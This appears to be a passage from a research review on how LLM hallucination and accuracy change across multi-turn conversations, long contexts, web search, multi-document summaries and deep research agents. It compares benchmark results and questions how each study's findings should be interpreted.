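Errors don't necessarily grow when one reply builds on another. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed claims through chains of AI agents that revised each other's answers, and hallucinations got worse in only 7.3% of the steps. This setup only loosely resembles a conversation with a chatbot, which doesn't normally revise its last reply when it answers a follow-up question.

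The follow-up questions are a more likely explanation. In law, the simulated user's prompt called for specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. One opening question asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic planned to visit his mother, which a model can answer from a well-known rule of evidence. A follow-up about how particular courts have applied the rule requires much more obscure knowledge.

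In a separate test with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when a paper or artwork didn't exist than when it was real but little known. The researchers suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure item to guess. Follow-up questions about minor cases or papers would encourage such guesses.

More specific replies would also score worse, even if the model were just as accurate about each detail. If the source supports each detail in a claim 90% of the time, independently, then a claim with two details is not fully supported 19% of the time, and a claim with four details 34% of the time.

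Fan and colleagues point to the questions when explaining why the rate fell in coding. Those conversations began with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model less opportunity to invent things. A short fix also calls fewer functions, so it is less likely to contain at least one error. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to law, where narrowing the question makes it harder. Asking the third question in a new conversation would show whether the model does any better, but HalluHard doesn't include that test.

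### The same question with and without a conversation

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, and split the correct answers into 4,467 required facts. They asked each question once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns, in which the model had written all the earlier replies. One conversation starts with how UK vehicle tax has changed over the past century, moves on to current policy, and ends with a question about the two extra documents that drivers need in Northern Ireland. Since the final question is the same both times, its difficulty cannot explain a change in the score.

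Qwen2.5 14B compared each answer with the reference answer, checking how many of the required facts it included and whether the reference supported or contradicted each of its statements. Only contradictions count as hallucinations. A statement that the reference neither supports nor contradicts lowers precision but doesn't count as a hallucination, whether it is true or invented.

| Model | Required facts covered | Statements supported | Statements contradicted |
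|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.4% → 55.4% | 24.3% → 24.1% | 3.4% → 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.0% → 51.7% | 18.1% → 17.7% | 3.3% → 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 41.9% → 42.6% | 32.2% → 29.2% | 3.5% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0% → 48.9% | 21.0% → 15.8% | 3.9% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 16.2% | 4.7% → 4.4% |

The score that combines coverage and precision fell in conversation for 12 of the 13 models, and nine of the falls were statistically significant. The main reason was that precision fell for every model, while coverage rose for eight of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, included as many of the required facts as before and did not contradict the reference noticeably more often, but it used 444 tokens per correct fact instead of 339.

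The hallucination score, which combines contradicted statements with contradicted facts, rose for 11 models, but the rise was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B. Most answers contained no contradictions, so the test could easily have missed a small increase in the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, hardly changed on any of these measures.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they varied how much of the earlier conversation Qwen2.5 7B could see, its hallucination score showed no clear pattern. The content of the earlier replies mattered more. In 100 finance conversations, they replaced the model's earlier replies with accurate ones written by people. The model then answered the final question better than it did after its own replies or when it saw the question alone. Some of this gain could come from hints, since an accurate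 reply about current vehicle tax, for example, might already mention the documents that the last question asks about.

The researchers also inserted text, some of it false, into the previous turn of conversations with GPT-4o. True but irrelevant text did the least harm, irrelevant errors did more, and errors about the topic of the question did the most. The test used 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well and without contradictions on its own, so its hallucination score had no room to improve, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the three kinds of text. Models are therefore vulnerable to false statements in the conversation, but their own earlier replies usually seem accurate enough that the damage is small.

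### Real patients' follow-up questions

Language models wrote the follow-up questions in HalluHard and drafted most of the earlier questions in KnowMT-Bench. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) instead used conversations from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, where patients ask questions of medical professionals whose credentials the moderators have verified. Five models answered the patients' questions in 238 of these conversations, each with its own earlier replies in context.

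GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. These scores aren't hallucination rates, because a reply that says nothing false but leaves out a warning the physician gave gets at most 50.

| Model | First question | Second | Third | Third, after physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
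| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

All five models did significantly worse on the third question than on the first. GPT-5's score didn't keep falling after that, averaging 61.4 over the fourth to sixth questions in the longer conversations.

Errors also came in runs. GPT-5's reply was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong reply, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. Munnangi and Savage describe this as errors compounding. But the runs may occur because some patients' problems make every question difficult, as with the runs of wrong answers about obscure topics.

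The last column of the table gives better evidence about the cause of the decline. The researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the physicians' and asked the later questions again. If the models' own mistakes had caused the decline, their scores should have recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 regained 3.5 of the 25 points it had lost. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did worse than before, and Gemini's small gain could be due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores fell because the follow-up questions are harder.

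The physicians' replies were also much shorter, averaging 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5. A model given only brief replies may write a brief one and leave out a warning, which could explain why three of the models did worse. Follow-up messages are hard to score this way. Some patients write little more than "That makes sense", and the physician replies with symptoms to watch for. A model that just responds politely may score zero even though it invented nothing.

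The experiment still casts doubt on Fan and colleagues' explanation that the rise in HalluHard comes from models repeating their mistakes. When the final question stayed the same, as in KnowMT-Bench, a preceding conversation added few contradictions. When the questions changed, scores fell much further, and accurate earlier replies did little to prevent it. HalluHard's questions also change from turn to turn, and those changes probably account for more of the rise than repeated mistakes do.

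### A long conversation about something else

The conversations in these studies have only a few turns. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested much longer ones in *MIRAGE*. They showed an AI assistant six charts and screenshots, then continued the conversation with unrelated software tasks. They asked the same 200 questions about the images when the context reached about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, and again at about 100,000 tokens, after the software had condensed the earlier conversation into a summary. The images contained the answers to only half of the questions.

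The researchers asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation, so a wrong answer to one could not affect the next. The design therefore separates the effect of the conversation's length from the effects of question difficulty and the model's earlier mistakes about the images.

An answer counted as correct only if the model also named the right source. The next table shows the share of answerable questions each model got right and its fabrication rate on unanswerable ones.

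| Model | Correct, 23,000 tokens | 80,000 | After summary | Fabricated, 23,000 tokens | 80,000 | After summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 22.7% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 42.0% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8% | 18.0% | 44.0% | 57.5% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0% | 1.0% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 72.0% | 53.1% |

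At 80,000 tokens, GPT-5 still correctly answered 94.0% of the questions it had got right at 23,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 73.9% correctly, but it also got some questions right that it had missed at 23,000, so its overall score fell by only 5.5 points. The five open models still correctly answered between 0% and 51.4% of the questions they had got right at 23,000.

Fabrication rose steeply for the two smaller Qwen models but halved for the largest, which also answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly. The drop in fabrication apparently came from the largest model replying more often that it had no answer, as some weak models did in Roig's tests. The two smaller models got more answers right after the summary than before it, apparently because the summary restored some of the lost details.

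A long conversation therefore need not make a strong model unreliable. However, the test was fairly easy for GPT-5. The added tasks were unrelated to the images, so there was little to confuse with the right answer, and 80,000 tokens is only 20% of GPT-5's context limit, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 27B, one of the other open models. Model size also matters, because all three Qwen models have the same limit and the larger ones kept far more of their correct answers. The test used only six images, so the exact percentages might be quite different for another set.

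### Looking things up at every turn

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate in HalluHard, but with search the model did slightly worse in coding, and GPT-5.2 thinking did slightly worse in law. The figures for research questions show which errors search removed. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the judge counts every claim with a false reference as unsupported, as its instructions for law require.

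| Model | False reference | Claim unsupported | Unsupported despite a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| With web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
| With web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |

With search, both models cited far fewer works that didn't exist or that they had described wrongly. But when GPT-5.2 cited a real source, the source still failed to support the claim almost half the time, so a working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. GPT-5.2 tended to find research papers, often as PDFs that it couldn't open, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from using sources that are easier to read.

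In *KnowMT-Bench*, giving Qwen2.5 7B relevant passages at every turn raised its combined score for coverage and precision from 17.7% to 41.0% and lowered its hallucination score from 3.8% to 2.0%. With these passages, the model did as well in conversation as on a single question. Searching with only the current question worked better than searching with the whole conversation, perhaps because the earlier replies added noise. These gains are close to a best case because the searched collection was made up of the reference documents for the test questions.

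Requiring a model to search can also lead it to make up more answers. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-30B to use its lookup tool before answering, its share of correct answers at 80,000 tokens rose by 14 points. But its fabrication rate rose from 20% to 96%, meaning it answered almost every question that had no answer. After the summary, the same instruction lowered the share of correct answers for all three Qwen models by 8 to 26 points.

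## Multi-document summaries, and what their failures share with the others

An assistant that searches before it replies usually has to combine several documents. People also give models sets of documents, such as a month of meeting notes or ten articles about the same bank. The documents may repeat or contradict one another, or each may contain one part of the answer. Belém and colleagues studied hallucination in this setting with 2024 models and reported that up to 75% of the summaries' content was hallucinated. That figure depends on an unusually broad definition of hallucination, but the study also found patterns that resemble those in long documents and conversations.

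### Two to ten documents with an answer key

For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated the documents with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Five of the ten topics are news stories, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and five are conversations, such as a doctor's appointment. For each topic, a model listed subtopics and then specific findings under each one. Under "managing stress", for instance, one finding is that a student suggests a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. The model then wrote 100 documents per topic, each about 750 words and containing a random selection of the findings, with every finding appearing in at least five documents. Because the researchers know which document contains which finding, they know what a good summary should include.

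Belém and colleagues grouped these documents into sets of two, three, four, five or ten. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B to summarise everything a set contained about one subtopic, as a bulleted list of single sentences. They asked for a clear and concise summary but didn't specify how many points to write. GPT-4o mini then compared each point with the listed findings on that subtopic. The researchers counted a point as hallucinated if it matched none of the findings, and as correct if it matched one even partially.

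By this count, the average hallucination rate ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents.

### Why the rates are so high

A point could fail this test without being false. It might belong to another subtopic, repeat an earlier point, be too general to match a particular finding, or report a part of the document that isn't on the list. The conversations have plenty of unlisted material, since each contains only about three listed findings in a thousand tokens.

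The number of findings also limits how well a model can score. The sets of two conversations contained only two findings on the requested subtopic. If each finding can match only one point, a summary with five points has a hallucination rate of at least 60%, even if all five are true. The published breakdown for conversations fits this explanation. With two documents, 71% of GPT-4o's points matched no finding on the subtopic. With three documents, which contained 3.6 such findings on average, the share fell to 59%, and with ten documents it was 56%.

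Two of the researchers read more than 700 points from summaries of two documents and sorted the errors into four types. Uninformative points restated the subtopic, offered a takeaway or were too general. Others broke the instructions by being off-topic or redundant. Some distorted the source, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, and a few had no support in the source. The table gives the results for news. A point could have more than one type of error, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

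| Model | Errors found | Uninformative | Broke instructions | Distorted the source | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

Two more researchers labelled 50 examples, and at least three of the four people chose the same label for about 81% of them.

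Only the last two types are hallucinations in the usual sense, and together they make up at most 26% of the 218 errors in the table. If the same share applied to the news rates of 20% to 45%, about 5% to 12% of the points would be unsupported. This estimate is rough, because the reviewers looked only at sets of two documents. But the 75% can't be compared with the rates that readers of novels reported in *FABLES*, or with most other figures for hallucination.

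### Lower coverage at a steady error rate

Coverage generally fell as the sets grew from two documents to ten. Belém and colleagues report that hallucination rates mostly changed by no more than about five points, and that only Gemini's rose by more, by up to ten points. In the breakdown for conversations, however, GPT-4o's rate fell by 15 points. Either way, adding documents increased omissions more than it increased hallucinations.

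Much of the fall in coverage occurs because larger sets of articles contain more findings to report. From two news articles to ten, the average number of findings on the subtopic rose from 5.2 to 9.2, but the summaries did not grow in proportion. A summary that correctly reports five findings covers 96% of the average for two articles and 54% of the average for ten, even with no additional errors. The sets of ten articles were also about five times as long (8,644 tokens compared with 1,766), so the experiment can't separate the effect of more documents from the effects of more text and more findings.

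In a second version, the prompt requested only points that appeared in at least two documents. The summaries got shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. In the manual review of news summaries, roughly six in ten of the errors with this prompt were points that only one document made. The models had trouble identifying which points the documents shared, even when the points themselves were true.

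### Topics that no document mentions

The researchers also adapted 250 examples to ask about a related subtopic that none of the documents discussed. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining to write one about 71% of the time on news documents. Models declined less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations, though Llama's rate dropped by less than eight percentage points.

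These figures count how often a model failed to decline, but they don't measure the content of the resulting summaries. Some may have contained invented findings, while others may have reported real findings on a neighbouring subtopic, which is a less serious mistake.

### Late points and attempts to remove them

Points near the end of a summary were less accurate than earlier ones for every model, with two documents as well as ten. But models often opened with a general remark that matched no finding, so accuracy rose over the first three points before it fell.

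The scoring explains some of the decline. GPT-4o and Gemini often ended with one or two takeaways, which counted as errors. Even the sets of ten articles also had only about nine findings on the subtopic, so a twelfth point, which only long summaries have, had little left to match. Comparing summaries with the same number of points and findings would show how much of the decline remains.

When the researchers cut all but the first five points from each summary of two articles, GPT-4o's hallucination rate fell by 6.1 percentage points, but its coverage also fell by 4.7. Filters that used a language model to find off-topic, repeated or uninformative points did no better. The strictest filter for off-topic points lowered GPT-4o's hallucination rate by 1.9 percentage points and its coverage by 8.6. No method changed the score that combines accuracy and coverage by more than about three points.

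### A hundred documents at once

In the original test, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues gave models all 100 documents on a topic, about 93,000 tokens, and asked for the findings on one subtopic, citing every document that contained each finding. They also told the models how many points to write, which avoids the later study's mismatch between the number of points and the number of findings.

The citation score in the next table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited documents that contain the finding) and recall (of the documents that contain the finding, the share the model cited). For "relevant only", the researchers used the answer key to pick up to 15,000 tokens of relevant documents.

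| Summariser | Coverage, all documents | Coverage, relevant only | Citations, all documents | Citations, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 81.4 | 22.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| People | not tested | 74.5 | not tested | 73.9 |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus covered slightly more of the findings than people did but were much worse at citing their sources. The human scores come from only ten summaries, which two annotators wrote in two-hour sessions. When the two models were given all 100 documents, their coverage fell moderately and their citation scores fell by more than half.

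Repetition probably explains the difference. A model needs only one document that contains a finding to report it, but it has to find every such document to cite it fully. GPT-4o's coverage was 54.0 even when it received 15,000 tokens of documents chosen at random. Real collections seldom repeat every important fact at least five times, so coverage of a fact that appears in a single report could be much lower.

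### More documents or more text

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total length constant. They started from two sets of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each question comes with 10 or 20 paragraphs from different articles. Two to four of these contain the needed facts, and the rest are about related subjects. The researchers removed some of the unneeded paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with neighbouring text from the same articles to restore the total length. The needed facts stayed in similar positions.

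Most models did better with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on one set of questions and 10% to 20% on the other. The exception was Qwen2.5, which did about equally well regardless of the number of documents. The next table shows scores for an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the questions grouped by length. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

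| Total length (tokens) | 2–4 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Within a row, the questions and the length stay the same, so the drop must come from splitting the text among more documents. Scores also fall from the top row to the bottom, but the rows contain different questions, and the longer ones may be harder.

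However, what the extra documents contain may matter at least as much as how many there are. A paragraph that a search program picked because it resembles the question is more confusing than the next paragraph of an article already in the set. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of related ones, the larger models improved on one set of questions as documents were added and got worse on the other. Hong and colleagues also found that near-misses lowered accuracy more than ordinary filler.

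The texts were short, at around 2,000 tokens, and the study measured wrong answers rather than hallucinations. Its prompt also let models reply that the documents did not contain the answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4o scored only 0.35 even when given only the needed paragraphs, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.62. GPT-4o may have declined to answer more often, but the published scores can't show this.

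*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* found a similar pattern with larger numbers of items, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. Accuracy fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that. Length alone can also lower accuracy, as Du and colleagues found when they added only blank space. Both problems apply when summarising a hundred reports.

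### Sources that disagree

The documents in *Summary of a Haystack* never contradict one another, so none of these results cover conflicting sources. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) describe how language models' summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and overweight the majority view. A claim-by-claim check could easily miss this. If eight reviews praise a hotel's location and two complain about it, eight reviews support the sentence "Guests liked the location", but it misrepresents the set by leaving out the two complaints.

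Their remedy is to decide what the summary should say before a language model writes it. The system turns each document into a list of beliefs, merges the lists using explicit rules for conflicts, and then has the model put the result into words. Sufficiently large models could do as well by combining the views as they wrote, but not consistently across model families.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) takes a related approach to news. Its system extracts claims from the articles, checks them for conflicts and writes the summary from selected claims, so readers can trace each part to a source. On one collection of news articles, the system scored 0.91 for faithfulness, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. The scores come from entailment models similar to those the system uses to filter its output, which could inflate its score, although the paper reports further checks, including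 one by people.

### Reports by research agents

Deep research agents combine far more sources than any of these tests, usually in stages. One component summarises search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, often called the orchestrator, writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked the output of each stage in three open-source systems against the input that stage received. They sampled up to ten sentences per component for each of 20 research tasks and used GPT-5 mini as the judge. Its verdicts on 50 sentences matched human ones 76% of the time.

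Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled outputs. The only component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. Several differences besides the number of documents could contribute to this gap. The systems use different models, and the weakest of the single-document summarisers ran on a small one. Some of the single-document components only copied passages. The count also includes missing and incomplete citations, which are harder to get right when the material comes from several places.

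A fairer test would give the same model the same articles one at a time and then together, because models differ even within one system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher ran on a small open model and the orchestrator on a leading one. In the researcher's notes, 70.8% of the sentences contained a mistake, and 79% of those mistakes were hallucinations, so about 56% of the sentences were unsupported. The equivalent figure for the orchestrator was about 10%.

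Figures for commercial agents also depend on the measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which 78% to 94% of citations supported the claim, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, which used 100 tasks chosen because they provoke hallucinations, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7% to 21% had support, but not in the document the agent cited.

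### Which patterns recur in long documents and conversations

Errors late in the output are the most consistent shared pattern. They appeared in summaries of single documents in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), in clinicians' labels of hospital summaries and in answers from memory. But no experiment has shown that they have the same cause. For answers from memory, the tests by Zhao and colleagues support facts exhaustion. Running out of relevant findings would be a close parallel in the document sets, where models often wrote more points than there were findings. The parallel would not be close for summaries of a single long article. The conversation studies mostly score whole replies and don't record where the errors fall.

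In all three settings, models also answer when there is nothing to find. This could be a general tendency from training, but one model's results suggest that the test matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 70B declined more often than any other model tested by Belém and colleagues, yet it answered 53% of Roig's questions about things absent from 32,000 tokens of documents. The two tests differ in prompts, length and the kind of answer required. Researchers could test whether the cause is the same by asking models for a missing fact and a summary of a missing subtopic from the same documents.

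Research agents have this problem too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* tested agents on 25 questions altered to have no answer. Gemini's agent recognised none of them as unanswerable, and OpenAI's recognised 28%. An agent from Salesforce recognised 80%, but it answered none of the 25 questions that did have answers correctly.

The evidence that multi-document summaries also neglect the middle of the input is weaker. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues say that their results confirm the "lost in the middle" effect, but they placed the relevant documents all first, all last or at random, and never grouped them in the middle. GPT-4o's combined score for coverage and citations was 13.8 with the relevant documents first, 24.1 with them last and 11.4 with them scattered. Claude 3 Opus's scores followed the same order, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the relevant documents first. All three models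 did worst when the documents were scattered, which could mean that they had trouble with the middle or that they work better when related documents are together.

Other studies disagree on which position helps. Wan and colleagues found the clearest loss in the middle for sets of abstracts. In simulated conversations, summaries mostly favoured the newest documents. Three of the five models that Belém and colleagues tested also took more of their faulty points from the last documents in the set, judging by copied wording. Research agents, by contrast, relied heavily on what they found early and used less of what came later, even when the later documents were more relevant. An agent chooses its next search based on what it has already found, whereas a model given ten documents together has not yet drawn any conclusions. Models used their sources unevenly in all these settings, but there is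 no sign of a single cause.

Models also commonly cover less without inventing much more. Long inputs reduced the share of facts that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 found by more than they increased fabrication. When models summarised 20 documents over several turns, their summaries got worse, but the share of citations to documents they hadn't been given hardly changed. The causes must differ at least in part. In the document sets, each additional document added findings to report. In the conversations, models received the same material whether it arrived all at once or in pairs, so the number of findings can't explain the loss. KnowMT-Bench doesn't fit the pattern, since most models covered at least as many required facts in conversation as before but added more unsupported material.

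Difficulty combining sources is perhaps the most likely common cause. Models struggled to identify the findings that documents share, to cite every document behind a finding and, in Roig's tests, to add up facts from different files. In the conversations studied by Handa and Azad, scores stayed well below those for the full question even when the search had found every relevant document. Many errors in summaries of novels also involved several parts of the story.

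The experiments that best isolate the problem give mixed results. Levy and colleagues found that the number of documents had an effect, but they can't rule out that the added documents were more confusing. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's tests, spreading facts through a long text lowered Claude Haiku's performance but not GPT-5 mini's. Automatic checkers may also count some correct combinations of facts as errors. A human-labelled test that put the same facts in one document and then in several would be more informative than another comparison of averages.

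### What a set of documents lacks

When a model starts to summarise ten documents, its context contains none of its own mistakes, whereas in a conversation it may already contain several. Self-conditioning can affect the summary only through what the model has already written in it, so it can't explain a bad first point. In the study by Belém and colleagues, the weak first points were mostly general remarks.

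Readers should also treat contradictions in documents and conversations differently. When a user corrects a detail in a conversation, the later message replaces the earlier one. But if two reports give different death tolls, their order in the prompt doesn't indicate which is right, so a good summary should mention both. A model that favours information appearing later in the prompt may therefore do well in a conversation but badly with a set of documents.

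News reports about the same event also often repeat an important fact, whereas a novel may state it only once. Repetition helps models notice the main points, but it can hide less common ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* grouped retrieved passages by meaning. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, although the two were almost equally relevant. If only one document reports a drug's side effect, an agent could easily leave it out.

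Systems that summarise in stages carry errors forward, because each stage uses the previous one's notes as a source. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through the stages. In AI-Q, about 15% of the errors started before the orchestrator, and in a second system 47% started with the component that drafts chapters. In one case, a search component invented a claim, and the later stages passed it on faithfully. But the orchestrator introduced most of the errors in AI-Q's reports, and most of those concerned citations. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, fewer than 2% of the agents' planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination.

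Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator passages copied from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% over 50 tasks, and citation precision, which measures whether the citations given support the claims, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. With a one-line instruction not to use uncited information, the share of claims with adequate citations was almost the same, at 69.6%. All three figures for this share have standard errors of three to four points, so the gain of five points could be due to chance.
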